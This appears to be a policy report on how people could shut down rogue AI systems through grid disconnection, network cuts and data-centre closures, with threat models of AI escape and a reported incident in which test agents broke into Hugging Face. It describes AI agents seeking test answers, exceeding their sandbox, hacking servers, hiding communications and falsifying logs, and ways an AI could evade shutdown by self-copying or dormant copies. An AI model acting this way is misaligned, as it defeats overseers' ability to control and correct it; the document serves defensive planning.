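Many data centres switched to backup power on 22 July 2026, after a high-voltage line failed in Northern Virginia. PJM, which runs the grid there and in neighbouring states, reports that data centres drawing 2,970 megawatts (MW) left the grid first. The sudden loss of demand disturbed the voltage, and a second group drawing 1,099 MW then left. Total demand on PJM's grid fell from 99,984 to 96,205 MW, almost 4 per cent (Howland, 2026, *PJM eyes data center, crypto reliability requirements*). PJM had seen similar events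 in July 2024 and February 2025, but this was the largest (Wharton, 2026, *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event*). After the 2024 event, investigators found that some backup systems count voltage disturbances and, after three within a minute, keep the site on its own power until staff reconnect it by hand.

In these events, data centres drawing thousands of megawatts lost grid power within moments and switched to their own supplies. Nobody was trying to stop the computers, and the operators were free to buy more fuel.

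### Data centres with their own power stations

Some developers build power stations on site, mostly fuelled by natural gas, to avoid waiting years for a grid connection. In March 2026, data centres worldwide had 2 gigawatts (GW) of on-site gas power in operation, and developers planned about 114 GW more across 115 projects, according to Bloomberg's *Data Centers Plan to Boost On-Site Gas Power 57-Fold, BNEF Says* (2026). Almost 90 per cent of the projects were in the United States. In *Bypassing the Grid*, Thomas counts 59 data centres with about 90 GW of planned generation, some of which would connect to the grid later.

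Much less than this is likely to exist soon. Cleanview's *Data Center Developers Want to Build Their Own Power Plants* projects that such sites will reach 3 GW by the end of 2026. Another 10 GW could follow in 2027 if every project with a signed tenant finished on time, which Cleanview thinks unlikely. Grid power is also cheaper. S&P Global puts on-site power at $160 to $170 per megawatt-hour, at least twice what large customers usually pay. It expects on-site generation to meet about a quarter of new data-centre demand by 2030, and most of these sites to move to grid power eventually.

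A site that burns gas from a pipeline still depends on an outside supply, but the pipeline company controls that supply, not the electric utility. If the site later connects to the grid and keeps its generators, anyone trying to shut it down will have to cut both supplies. Governments have more leverage before a site opens. New Mexico, for example, blocked a planned pipeline that would have fuelled one of OpenAI's Stargate data centres, and Cleanview calls this a major setback for the project.

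### Grid disconnection as a last resort

In their Brown University white paper, Colgan and colleagues sort the possible responses to an out-of-control AI system into six levels of escalation. Grid disconnection comes last because it is the most costly and least precise.

| Rung | Who acts | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Detect and monitor | Developer or deployer | The system hides its activity, or nobody watches closely enough |
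| 2. Disconnect it voluntarily or cancel its credentials | Developer or cloud provider | It holds accounts that no human knows about |
| 3. Shut down the model | Developer | Copies already run on machines the developer doesn't control |
| 4. Shut down the facility | Data-centre operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised, and a court order takes time |
| 5. Force network companies to disconnect it | Internet carriers, exchanges and the building's operator | Many companies have to act, one missed route is a problem, and the legal powers are unsuitable or untested |
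| 6. Disconnect the site from the grid | Utility, grid operator or government | Backup power keeps it running, or the system uses computers abroad |

The sixth rung matters only if the others fail. Colgan and colleagues give four ways this could happen: the developer is unwilling to act, the developer is unable to act, the AI system has turned the developer's own credentials and monitoring against the developer, or people can't agree quickly enough that they have lost control. A capable AI system could cause all four at once by deceiving or coercing the people in charge, so they shouldn't be treated as independent.

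AI companies are trying to speed up the less drastic shutdown steps. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that OpenAI set itself the goal of fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe cases after AI agents escaped their controls and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Automation removes the wait for a person to decide, but it relies on software that a hostile system might also compromise.

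The white paper's main scenario involves a moderately dangerous system that a mid-sized firm creates by licensing an advanced model and adapting it for commercial cyber operations. The firm runs it in a rented part of a data centre. Over several weeks, the system breaks into a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospitals, and extracts payments disguised as consulting fees. It creates new credentials under the firm's billing account, so nobody has a full list of what it can reach. It also gives the firm false logs, so the firm's monitoring shows nothing wrong. The original developer can't intervene because the licence gives it no control over the adapted system or the hardware.

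Colgan and colleagues chose this middle case because officials might quickly disregard legal and organisational obstacles if civilisation were threatened. They identify five ways an order to cut the power could fail. One is that the hardware may be hard to find, since running a model takes far less computing power than training it and many small, inconspicuous sites could do it. Another is backup power, which kept data centres running when they lost their grid connection in two recent events. Legal and institutional uncertainties could also defeat the order.

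*Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue* (Heatmap, 2026) explains that American electricity law wasn't written for urgently disconnecting an industrial customer because its computers are harming people thousands of miles away. A court could eventually order the disconnection, but by then the system might have copied itself elsewhere. Colgan and colleagues still see the courts as the realistic route if companies won't act voluntarily, and call a grid cut "at best a weak backstop". They think cutting the power is unlikely to work if the system can re-establish itself on other computers faster than people can detect it and issue an order.

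The white paper covers only American authority and considers one system at a time. An off-switch for many systems would probably be used in a graver emergency, when officials might ignore the legal obstacles. The physical obstacles would be greater, because there would be more sites to find and more generators to stop.

### One known site

The easiest case is a single data centre at a known address. In September 2026, New Jersey found that DataOne's Microsoft-linked site in Vineland had 62 generators without permits. The state imposed a record $1.07 million fine and set a 45-day deadline (Morales, 2026, *New Jersey hits Microsoft-linked AI data center with record fine*). The generators could keep running in the meantime, according to Outrider's *New Jersey says DataOne's 62 generators are illegal*.

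Officials would surely act faster against a dangerous AI system than they did in a permit dispute. But if Cedar were running there, a grid cut alone would still leave it with the generators. The site also had a 1.5-million-gallon fuel tank, again without a permit. A gallon of generator fuel yields very roughly 10 to 14 kilowatt-hours of electricity, depending on the fuel, so a full tank could supply 100 MW for about six to nine days.

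To stop Cedar sooner, someone would have to shut off the generators and disconnect the batteries inside the site. A cooperative operator could just turn off the servers. If the operator refuses, cutting the grid supply at least forces the site to use up its fuel. Officials could then block fuel deliveries and wait, but Cedar would have days to copy itself elsewhere if its network connection still worked.

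The government might also not want to stop the site. SpaceXAI has expanded its Colossus data centre with dozens of temporary gas turbines (Gaffney, *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI's Colossus*). In June 2026 the US Justice Department intervened on the company's side in a lawsuit over gas turbines at one of its data centres. The Department of Defense called that data centre critical to national security (DiGangi, 2026, *DOJ intervenes on behalf of xAI in data center gas turbine lawsuit*). Officials who had argued in court for keeping the power on might hesitate to cut it.

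### Several rivals on many grids

Suppose Alder, Birch and Cedar run in 30 data centres on several grids, and utilities disconnect all 30 at noon. A site whose generators fail to start shuts down within about 15 minutes. One with 12 hours of fuel stops at midnight, and one with 48 hours stops at noon two days later. A site with its own gas supply keeps running. The shutdown therefore takes days even though every site loses grid power at once, and Birch can move its work to the sites that are still running.

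Even if the utilities could also stop the generators, some sites would probably stay on. If each of the 30 disconnections had a 95 per cent chance of success, independently of the others, the chance that all would succeed would be about 21 per cent (0.95^30). On average, one or two sites would still be running, which would be too many if a single site could do the harm.

Rival developers may also become harder to shut down through the grid as they build their own power supplies. The Stargate partnership between OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank expects to generate much of its own electricity, according to CoStar's *Batteries, on-site power plants may accelerate launch of new data centers* (2026). SpaceXAI already relies on turbines. If Alder and Birch used sites with their own power and only Cedar depended on the grid, a power cut meant to stop all three would stop only Cedar.

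Some large AI sites are clustered in a few states, which would make cutting their power slightly easier. Of the 99 large sites that Epoch AI tracks, 29 are in Texas, Ohio and Virginia. The grid operator PJM covers Ohio and most of Virginia, and another, ERCOT, covers most of Texas. These two operators could coordinate many of the disconnections, although local utilities would have to carry them out.

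Disconnecting many large sites at once could endanger the grid, because its frequency rises when demand suddenly falls below generation. Henry's *Large Load Risk* reports that the July event caused a rapid frequency spike across the whole eastern grid of North America, and that control systems took longer than usual to correct it. By Epoch AI's figures, the four largest known sites on that grid could together draw about 3.6 GW, nearly as much as PJM lost in July. Grid operators would therefore have to disconnect sites in stages, which would warn the AI systems at the sites disconnected later.

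### Why a regional blackout would hit homes first

A utility can usually disconnect a large data centre at its own substation without cutting power to the neighbours. Officials would consider blacking out a whole region only if they didn't know which buildings to target, or if there were too many to disconnect one by one.

A regional blackout would disrupt homes and hospitals before it stopped a well-equipped data centre. Most homes would lose power immediately. Hospitals have generators for essential equipment but would lose some other services. The data centre would run on its own generators and, as the blackout went on, compete with hospitals for diesel.

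American authorities already use this difference. During a heatwave in July 2026, the Energy Department told data centres on the East Coast to run on their generators to leave more power for residents' air conditioning (Hale 2026, *US Energy Dept tells data centers to use backup generators during heatwave*). The grid operator PJM also warned that large customers might have to be ready to switch to backup power within 15 minutes, but it never used the measure, according to ReliabilityFirst. In August PJM proposed making data centres switch when supplies run dangerously low, according to a Reuters report quoted in Slashdot's *US Grid Operator PJM Proposes Forcing Data Center Off Grid During Emergencies*.

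These procedures let grid operators reach data centres quickly and get them off the grid. But they are meant to save electricity for other customers while the data centres keep computing, so a data centre that fully complied with an instruction to disconnect would leave Alder running.

### A disconnection built in advance

Colgan and colleagues criticise current policy proposals for focusing on who should decide to stop an AI system and neglecting how to carry out that decision. A switch that disconnects the servers from all their power sources, including the batteries and generators, could partly fill this gap. Some computer rooms already have an emergency power-off button for fires. A version for AI emergencies would let people on site shut down the whole facility by hand, and the switch would have no network connection through which an AI system could disable it.

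Such a switch would remove the problem of backup power. If staff tested it regularly, officials would also know in advance whether it works and how long a shutdown takes. It would need a lock to prevent restarting, because a power cut doesn't erase the model's files and Birch could resume when the electricity returned. Like a lock built into chips, the switch would also give intruders a target.

American regulators could require something like this. NERC, which sets reliability standards for the North American grid, must file its first standards for large computing sites by the end of 2026 and a plan for further ones by 31 March 2027. Henry describes work on rules that would make data centres stay connected through brief faults and return to the grid gradually after longer ones. Regulators could also require a tested way to disconnect a site completely before it joins the grid, but a site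 that generates all its own power might never apply to join.

*Can't we just unplug it?* suggests that faster ways to shut down data centres may help only a little if AI systems gain power before people notice. A switch can't help people who don't know they need it or can't find the right building. It would help most in a case like the white paper's scenario, once people had traced the system to a particular data centre and the only remaining obstacles were the operator and its generators.

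## Cutting network connections

Cutting network connections leaves each data centre's computers running, so it disrupts any one site less than a power cut would. It is most useful against systems that run across many sites, because their parts have to communicate.

### What a cut stops

If every link between data centres failed at once, Alder could not copy itself to a new host, and copies of Cedar at different sites could not share results. Each copy would continue any work it could do alone, and would reconnect to the others if the links came back.

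Egypt's government took the country offline for five days during mass protests in 2011, with a similar effect on infected computers. In *Analysis of Country-wide Internet Outages Caused by Censorship*, Dainotti, Squarcella and colleagues tracked the stray traffic that infected machines send to unused Internet addresses. Some of the Egyptian machines apparently belonged to a botnet, a group of hijacked computers that wait for orders from a controller. The botnet began a worldwide scan on 31 January, but its Egyptian members joined only after the country reconnected on 2 February. Machines carrying the Conficker worm needed no orders and kept scanning for other computers to infect. Some of their traffic still left the country, because Egypt's method mainly stops incoming data.

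A capable AI system could behave more like the worm. Copies of Birch could agree in advance what each would do if it lost contact, although once cut off, none could find out whether the others had changed the plan. Cutting connections is therefore most useful against systems that need fresh instructions or new hosts, and least useful against a copy that already has everything it needs to do harm where it is.

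### How the Internet holds together

The Internet consists of many separately run networks, belonging to telephone companies, universities, cloud companies and others. Each network has blocks of numerical addresses and uses the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to announce to its neighbours which addresses it can reach. The neighbours pass these announcements on, and routers use them to choose a path for each piece of data. If a network withdraws its announcements, the rest of the Internet has no path for sending data to it. Nobody runs this system centrally, but a group of large backbone companies, known as Tier 1 networks, has the most influence because so many other networks reach the rest of the Internet through them.

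People use names such as example.com in place of numerical addresses. The domain name system (DNS) looks up the address for each name. The root servers are at the top of this system and direct a query to the right directory, such as the one for names ending in .com.

Networks also have to connect physically. Many do so at exchange points, where they plug into shared equipment and hand traffic to each other. Undersea cables carry more than 99 per cent of the traffic between continents. The figures below come from the RAND paper *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025).

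| Part | How many | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Routing | No published list of Tier 1 networks | Each network's operator. Most Tier 1 networks are probably based outside the United States |
| Root name servers | 13, with nearly 2,000 copies around the world | 12 operators: nine based in the United States and one each in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan |
| Exchange points | More than 1,000 | Many companies and associations of networks |
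| Undersea cables | More than 600 active or planned | Telephone companies, and increasingly large Internet companies |

### Three routes to a global shutdown

Vermeer asks what the United States could do, alone and at short notice, about an AI system that has spread around the world and threatens catastrophe. The options include a global Internet shutdown, nuclear electromagnetic pulses, and AI tools that would fight the rogue system. Vermeer describes three ways to attempt the shutdown and finds the assumptions behind each hard to believe.

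The first option is for all the Tier 1 companies to withdraw their routes together, which would make most of the Internet unreachable. For this to work, the US government would need control of nearly all of these companies at once, including the foreign ones, and would need to stop their routing quickly. Smaller networks would also have to be unable to take their place. Vermeer doubts this last condition most, because a capable AI system might build new routes through machines it already controlled. Other operators' monitoring systems might also treat the sudden change as a fault and automatically reverse it.

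Shutting down the root name servers looks easier to organise, since nine of the 12 operators are in the United States and the others are in allied countries. However, Vermeer expects most lookups to fail only after about a day, because computers all over the Internet keep copies of earlier answers. An AI system could also avoid lookups by storing the numerical addresses it needs.

Vermeer may be a little too dismissive here, because ordinary software also depends on domain names. A missing address record caused Amazon's October 2025 outage, for example, and an AI system that had made no preparations could have the same problem. But a day is plenty of time to save a list of addresses, and most people would have no such list. This shutdown is the easiest of the three to arrange, but it would probably hurt the public more than its target.

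The third way is to disconnect the exchanges and cables. A few exchanges, including those in São Paulo, Frankfurt, Amsterdam, London and Ashburn, Virginia, carry a disproportionate share of international traffic. Vermeer estimates that closing the top 10 to 20 exchanges and disabling important groups of cables would disrupt a significant majority of Internet traffic. Those exchanges are at most 2 per cent of the total. This resembles the theory of hubs, in which removing a small fraction of the hubs breaks up a network, although engineers dispute how well that theory describes the physical Internet.

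Disrupting most traffic is much easier than stopping all of it. Disconnecting every exchange would take thousands of people at hundreds of sites and the agreement of nearly every country. Even then, satellites and private links would remain. Large Internet companies, including some that host AI systems, connect directly to each other and lay their own fibre on land and under the sea, so much of their traffic never passes through a public exchange. Closing the exchanges might therefore cut off a hospital while two copies of Alder kept communicating over their cloud provider's own cables. Officials would need the provider's cooperation to close those cables, and a provider willing to cooperate could turn off the servers instead.

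All three methods would at best contain the AI system. People would still have to find and remove every copy, and organise this without the Internet. Vermeer suggests first sending AI tools to find the copies, then using the shutdown to limit further spread. The tools would have to go first because they would travel over the same network.

Vermeer is pessimistic partly because the question rules out lengthy coordination with other countries. The paper recommends that governments plan together before a crisis so that they could respond quickly at the local, regional and national levels. Governments already have a lot of practice disconnecting their own countries.

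### What national shutdowns achieved

Egypt's shutdown was fast and needed few participants. At 20:00 GMT on 27 January 2011, 2,928 blocks of Egyptian addresses were visible from the rest of the world. Dainotti and colleagues found that about 2,500 of them disappeared within a 20-minute period later that evening, and only 176, or 6 per cent, were left by 23:30. Fifty-one networks managed Egypt's addresses, but six held most of them. *Egypt Leaves the Internet* (Cowie, 2011), a report written that night for the monitoring company Renesys, named four big providers whose customers had all gone offline. The physical layout also helped. According to Dainotti and colleagues, the land links from all of Egypt's undersea cables ended in a single building, which belonged to the state telephone company.

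Some connections survived. A provider called Noor Group kept all 83 of its address blocks online for four days. Its customers included the stock exchange and two large banks. Observers guessed that the government had spared Noor for their sake, but nobody confirmed this. Cables that cross Egypt between Europe and Asia also seemed unaffected, so the government isolated its own networks without cutting off other countries. Reconnecting was as quick as disconnecting, and more than 2,500 blocks were back within half an hour.

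In 2011, Libya's government had even fewer companies to command. The country had two undersea cables, both ending in Tripoli, and one state-owned network that dominated the rest. Twelve of the 13 address blocks registered to the country disappeared within minutes. Customers of a satellite provider were outside the state-owned network's control, but Dainotti and colleagues think somebody later jammed the signal.

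Iran has used several methods. It has two gateways to the global Internet, one run by a state company that carries most of the traffic and the other by a research institute. Aceto, Persico and Pescapè (2026), in *Iran's January 2026 Internet Shutdown*, describe how the government's approach changed:

- In November 2019, Iranian providers withdrew their routes for about six days.
- In September 2022, the authorities shut down mobile networks at night but left fixed lines on, which limited the economic damage.
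- In June 2025, during a war with Israel, they filtered traffic at the national gateway. International traffic fell by about 90 per cent, but millions of people still got partial access with tools for evading censorship.

The shutdown of 8 January 2026 was more thorough. Traffic began to fall sharply at 16:30 GMT and had nearly stopped by 18:45. About 98 per cent of Iran's ordinary routes stayed in place, so networks abroad could still direct data there, but filters at the edge of the network blocked it. At first the authorities also cut the domestic network and landlines, and only about 3 per cent of Iranian addresses responded to probes from outside the country. Connections began to return after ten days.

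A second shutdown lasted from 28 February, when American and Israeli air strikes started, until 26 May. Cloudflare (2026) measured traffic at well under 1 per cent of its previous level. This time the authorities had a system of exceptions ready. Madory (2026), in *Iran's Internet Blackout*, reports that officials, state media figures and other allies of the government had "white SIM cards" with unfiltered access, while some 90 million people had only a slow domestic network. Filtering makes such exceptions easy because an operator can choose which users and services to let through.

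### Small leaks and early warnings

These governments wanted to stop large numbers of people from communicating, and a cut that stops 99 per cent of traffic does that. An AI system might need only a small part of the remaining 1 per cent.

A partial cut can slow copying a great deal and leave coordination almost untouched. If Cedar's model is a one-terabyte file, it can send a full copy of itself abroad in about 2.2 hours over a connection that carries a billion bits a second. If filtering leaves it only 10 million bits a second, the copy takes just over nine days, but a thousand-character message to another copy still takes less than a thousandth of a second to send, plus the usual transit delay. Trading needs little data too. During Iran's second shutdown, Bitcoin activity in the country recovered to over 75 per cent of its usual level, according to EconoTimes' *Bitcoin Activity in Iran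 Recovered Above 75% of Baseline During Shutdown* (2026), although general traffic stayed below 1 per cent until the end.

The time a shutdown takes also matters more against a machine. Iran's cut in January took about two and a quarter hours, long enough for Cedar to send one copy if its connection kept working at full speed until the last minute. Egypt's took 20 minutes, long enough to send only 15 per cent of the file. Iran's main gateway also began withdrawing routes for a newer type of Internet address almost five hours before the main cut. These addresses carried less than 1 per cent of the traffic, so few users would have noticed, but anyone watching the public routing data could have seen the change.

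Making connections slow and unreliable is probably the worst choice against AI systems. In the days before Iran's January shutdown, when users were already reporting disruptions, human web traffic to Cloudflare fell to about 35 per cent of its peak, and the share from automated programs rose. Aceto and colleagues suggest that people get frustrated with bad connections and give up, whereas a program tries again. A public holiday on 2 January may explain some of the drop, but not the whole pattern.

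### Why a border makes the difference

A national shutdown works because one government can give orders to every company that connects the country to the outside world, and there may be very few of them. In 2012 Cowie and others at Renesys counted these companies in each country to estimate roughly how many phone calls it would take to disconnect it. TechZone360 (2012) reports that 61 countries and territories had only one or two. About 32 countries, including the United States, Canada and the Netherlands, had more than 40 each, which Renesys considered extremely resistant to disconnection, according to Quartz. The count is old and is useful only if the companies obey, but it points to a serious problem for an off-switch, because the United States has most of the world's AI computing power and is among the hardest countries to cut off. Egypt and Libya were easy to disconnect partly because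 they had so little infrastructure.

A country goes offline when it loses its connections to the rest of the world, but shutting down the whole Internet means separating all networks from each other, including those within the same country. No government has authority over all of them. Exceptions also matter more in a global shutdown. Noor Group's 83 address blocks stayed online without undermining Egypt's shutdown, because a few connected banks could not put the protesters back online. In a global shutdown, one surviving network with customers in many countries could reconnect much of what the others had separated.

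Several national shutdowns together might come close to a global one. Suppose Alder has copies in ten countries, and each government can cut every network connection across its border. Nine of the ten governments have to act to stop copies in different countries from communicating, because copies in any two countries still online can reach each other. All ten have to act to stop Alder from spreading to an eleventh country, and if even one acts a day late, a copy could get out first.

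In the running example, the data centres of the two cloud companies are spread across two countries. If one government closes its border to network traffic, the copies of Alder, Birch and Cedar in that country lose contact with those in the other, but the copies in the second country can still reach the rest of the world. If both governments close their borders, the systems are confined to the two countries, but they can still run, and copies in the same country can still communicate with each other. To separate those copies, the governments would have to cut domestic links too, as Iran did for a time in January. Aceto and colleagues report that the Iranian government controls all the major telephone companies in one way or another, which is not true of the United States.

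Exceptions could reduce the harm to people, but they would have to be chosen carefully. Iran allowed a short list of foreign services after its first shutdown, and according to monitors cited by Aceto and colleagues, the list included ChatGPT and the code-sharing site GitHub. A government trying to contain AI systems would have to leave services like these off its list while keeping hospitals, payments and the people carrying out the shutdown connected. If a hospital's records and a dangerous AI system are in the same company's cloud, a filter that allows all of that company's traffic would keep both connected.

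Officials who know which data centres are involved can avoid most of this by cutting those buildings' connections and leaving the public Internet running. They would still have to find every cable and wireless link. The best time to cut them is before anyone cuts the power, so that Cedar can't move elsewhere while its site runs on generators.

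## AI systems that run outside the large facilities

Cutting the power or the network only works on buildings that people know about. If Cedar's owner also keeps a copy on a server in an ordinary office, that copy may keep running after every large data centre has stopped. The argument's fourth premise is that few dangerous systems run in such places. Whether this is true depends on how much hardware an AI system needs. Training a system takes far more hardware than running one copy of it.

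### From training a model to running it

Training a leading model takes a large facility. Epoch AI estimates that a company with the equivalent of a million Nvidia H100 chips could train dozens of models on the scale of OpenAI's GPT-4 at once, so each would need a few tens of thousands of chips. GPT-4 came out in 2023, and the computing used to train leading models is growing four- to fivefold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), although data after early 2025 are thin. Nobody could hide a project of that size in an office, so closing the large data centres would almost certainly stop anyone from training a new leading model.

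Training produces a file of numbers, and any server with enough memory to hold that file can run a copy. Running enough copies to serve the public takes far more hardware. OpenAI used about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and roughly half of its computing that year went to running its models for around a billion users. That is about 850,000 H100-equivalents, or one for every 1,200 users.

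The number of copies a dangerous system needs depends on its task. Alder might need as much hardware as OpenAI to replace the staff of thousands of firms, but only a single server to steal one company's designs.

### A trillion parameters on gaming cards

The memory a copy needs is easy to work out. A model's parameters are the numbers in its file. If a model has one trillion of them, stored at 4 bits each, and 8 bits make a byte, the file takes up

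10¹² × 4 / 8 = 5 × 10¹¹ bytes, or 500 GB

A high-end gaming card has 24 GB of memory, so holding the model's 500 GB file takes at least 21 cards. In practice it takes a few more, because a running model also has to store the text it is working on. An H100 has 80 GB, so seven would hold the file, and a standard server has eight H100s.

Some models of this size are open-weight, meaning anyone can download their parameters and run them. Amazon's Ergo, released on 1 December 2026, has 1.1 trillion parameters and would need at least 23 gaming cards. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, has 2.8 trillion and would need 59.

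Speed depends mostly on how fast the cards can read their memory. Ergo uses about 55 billion of its parameters to produce each token, a word or part of a word. At 4 bits each, that means reading 27.5 GB per token. A card such as Nvidia's RTX 4090 reads about 1,000 GB a second, so 23 of them in one room, each handling its part of the model in turn, could produce at most about 36 tokens a second. That is faster than most people read, though the real speed would be lower.

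Spreading the same cards over 23 homes would slow the copy down badly. If each transfer between homes took 20 milliseconds, the transfers would add almost half a second to every token, and the copy would produce about two tokens a second for each request. It could work on many requests at once, but a network cut would stop them all. Links between chips matter enough that an index announced in Epoch AI's *Our latest work* in November 2026 compares hardware by memory and communication as well as arithmetic speed.

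There are many gaming computers, but most have less memory than this. VoxBooster, a website that collects gaming statistics, cites an estimate of 936 million PC players worldwide. The most common card among users of the game store Steam is Nvidia's RTX 3060, with a share of 3.99 per cent. It usually has 12 GB, so the trillion-parameter model would need 42 of them. If one player in a thousand owned a 24 GB card, which is only a guess, there would be enough cards for about 44,000 copies, but somebody would have to bring the cards together to run the model at a useful speed. It would be much easier for a company that wants a private copy to buy a server.

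Smaller models need only one graphics card. In 2025 Epoch AI found that the best gaming card, which cost less than $2,500, could run models that matched the leading models of 6 to 12 months earlier. Their true lag behind the leading models may be longer, because developers are more likely to tune small models to do well on particular tests.

### Computing power beyond the largest owners

According to Epoch AI, 29 per cent of the world's known AI computing power, or about 5.8 million H100-equivalents, did not belong to the five largest owners at the end of 2025. Much of this is easy to find because it belongs to CoreWeave, xAI and the big Chinese companies. Excluding those companies leaves about 17 per cent of the world total, or 3.4 million H100-equivalents. One per cent of that would fill more than 4,000 eight-chip servers, each able to hold a trillion-parameter model.

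The real amount outside the large operators could be higher, because Epoch AI leaves smuggled chips out of its ownership figures and gaming cards out of its count of Nvidia's AI chips. It could also be lower, because the figures count chips when the maker delivers them, and installation takes time. Of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025, about 16 million were running by then if installation takes three months, or about 12 million if it takes six.

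The leading AI developers use only part of the large facilities. If cloud companies closed only those developers' accounts, anyone could still rent machines and run an open-weight model on them. Shutting down whole data centres would stop the models running on rented machines too, but not copies on private servers.

### The three-month gap

Owners of private hardware can run only the models they can get. Most of the best models are closed, meaning that their developers keep the parameters secret. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how long open-weight models lag behind closed ones by taking an open-weight model's score on a common index and finding the date when a publicly available closed model first reached that score.

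On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, and the best model overall, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached Kimi's level 93 days earlier, so Kimi was 93 days behind. The best American open-weight model, Ergo, was 177 days behind. The gap grows by a day each day until a better open-weight model comes out, so Kimi was only 64 days behind when its parameters were released on 4 November. Some earlier releases were 71 to 130 days behind. Epoch AI, using a different index, puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months.

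If a dangerous ability first appears in a closed model, people have perhaps three to six months before anyone can download something similar. A shutdown in that period could remove the ability from the world if nobody had copied the closed model. After that, the ability would also exist outside the large facilities, and no developer can recall a file that thousands of people have downloaded. Raschka adds that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they had not released. That would lengthen the period, but only if the companies noticed the danger in their own tests.

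A model's average score can also obscure its strength in a particular skill. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that in October 2026 the open-weight model GLM 5.3 turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes. The fourth premise is already doubtful for this kind of harm.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills. OpenAI had reduced their usual safeguards for the test and had meant to keep them off the Internet. According to OpenAI (2026), the agents were looking for the answers to the test and worked out that Hugging Face might have them. According to an independent investigation, about 700 agents took part in the attack over six days, and some 1,200 exchanged messages (Washington Examiner, *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging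 Face in hacking incident*, 2026).

The agents ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that they reached a limited set of internal datasets and several service credentials. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that they also took full control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters. Hugging Face found no sign that the agents had altered the public models and datasets on its platform, and confirmed that its software packages were clean. As of its 16 July account, it was still checking whether they had reached customers' data. OpenAI's customer data and products were unaffected.

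Hugging Face removed the agents' access and rebuilt the affected machines before it knew whose agents they were. After an alert on 19 July, OpenAI began stopping the tests, and a day later it connected them to the attack. It then deactivated the main model involved, an internal research prototype, and encrypted its parameters.

This is partly good news for an off-switch. The agents acted on other companies' computers, but neither company describes a copy of the model running outside OpenAI's machines, so OpenAI could stop the agents by stopping its own tests. The delay is more worrying, because agents first reached the Internet without permission on 26 May, 54 days before the alert. One OpenAI team noticed some of this in late May, but the people who handled a related security problem in July didn't understand how much the agents were communicating.

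The attack may also have needed little hardware. If one eight-chip server could run 50 agents at once, 700 agents would fit on 14 servers. Fifty is a guess, and OpenAI says the agents used a lot of computing for reasoning, but even ten times as many servers would be a small part of a large data centre. OpenAI expects other companies' models, including open-weight ones, to reach similar abilities soon. If someone ran such a model privately, no developer could end an attack by stopping a test. The kill-switch bill that followed the incident (Stan, 2026, *US bill would let DHS shut down 'rogue' AI models*) would be little help against a downloaded copy.

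In controlled tests, some AI agents have copied themselves to other computers, so officials can't assume that a capable system will stay where its owner put it.

### What the remnants could still do

A shutdown that misses some copies can still remove most of a system's power. Suppose Cedar has 100,000 copies in large data centres and 200 on private servers. If people close the data centres, the remaining copies would need about 500 days to do what the whole system could do in one, assuming the work divides evenly. They would also struggle to grow, because the companies that rent out computing power would be closed, and buying or hijacking many machines would make the copies easier to find.

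But a job that one copy can finish in a week still takes a week, however many other copies have stopped. The fourth premise is therefore much stronger for a system taking over an economy than for one breaking into a single laboratory.

The usual reason not to fear a few rogue copies is that companies and governments have far more AI to fight them with. A collective shutdown weakens this argument because it turns off the defenders' AI too. Hugging Face faced a smaller version of this problem in July, when it tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models and their safety filters blocked the requests for containing real attack code. It then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines and worked through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, a job that it says would usually take days.

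People carrying out a shutdown would need similar machines, already set up and disconnected from anything they planned to cut, so private hardware would be useful to both sides. If a government banned powerful private servers to make the fourth premise true, it would also take them away from hospitals, banks and others that might have to defend themselves while the large facilities were closed.

### Containing a system and neutralising it

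Copies can also survive without running. The 500 GB file from the earlier calculation fits on a portable drive, which needs no electricity or network connection to retain the file.

A system may survive containment, so Gruetzemacher follows it with a stage called threat neutralisation, which removes the threat itself. If people lift containment before neutralising the threat, the system can start again from roughly where it left off.

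Something similar happened at OpenAI a few weeks before the company understood the problem. By 4 July the agents' activity had crashed an internal software service, which they had been using as a message board. The security team removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the service, which happened to erase the messages. But the model still had the same tendencies, and the tests resumed. By 8 July agents had got back onto the Internet and set up a new message board.

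A system is harder to neutralise if it is working against the people trying to stop it. If Alder, Birch and Cedar had caused a crisis only by reacting to each other too quickly, engineers might just need to disconnect them from each other and restart each in a restricted "safe mode" for checks. A hostile system could hide, and Gruetzemacher suggests that it might leave dormant copies on consumer devices, ready to restart when people relaxed the restrictions. Even a system that had made no such plans would probably restart by default when its servers came back on.

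The best time to act is during what Gruetzemacher calls the self-exfiltration window, the short period after a capable system has escaped control but before it has spread to other machines. The system still depends on computers that people can identify, so containing it might be almost the same as neutralising it. Later, it might have spread to consumer devices, which an order to close data centres would not affect. Gruetzemacher also considers a swarm of fairly weak, unsophisticated agents that copy themselves across clouds and private devices and would together be difficult to eradicate.

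People could clean up the remaining copies with AI tools that hunt for them. Vermeer suggested using these tools before an Internet shutdown, but Gruetzemacher thinks they are more useful afterwards, because they can't quickly cut off the computing and power that a system needs. After a shutdown, though, the tools would still need working computers and a network to search. Gruetzemacher also thinks a hunting tool would probably need as much freedom to act as the system it was hunting. If so, people would have to be very confident in the tool.

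The only certain method is to leave some restrictions in place indefinitely. For example, people could restore electricity but keep computers and phones disconnected from each other. A hidden system would have good reason to stay quiet, and the pressure to reconnect would grow as months passed without any sign of it. Replacing the network and computing equipment would be almost as safe. Gruetzemacher doubts that anyone would choose either course unless the incident had already come close to destroying humanity.

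To turn the power back on safely, people would still have to find and defeat Alder, Birch and Cedar one by one, although they would have more time and the systems would be much weaker. If they removed every copy of Alder and Cedar but missed one of Birch, Birch would return without its two rivals.

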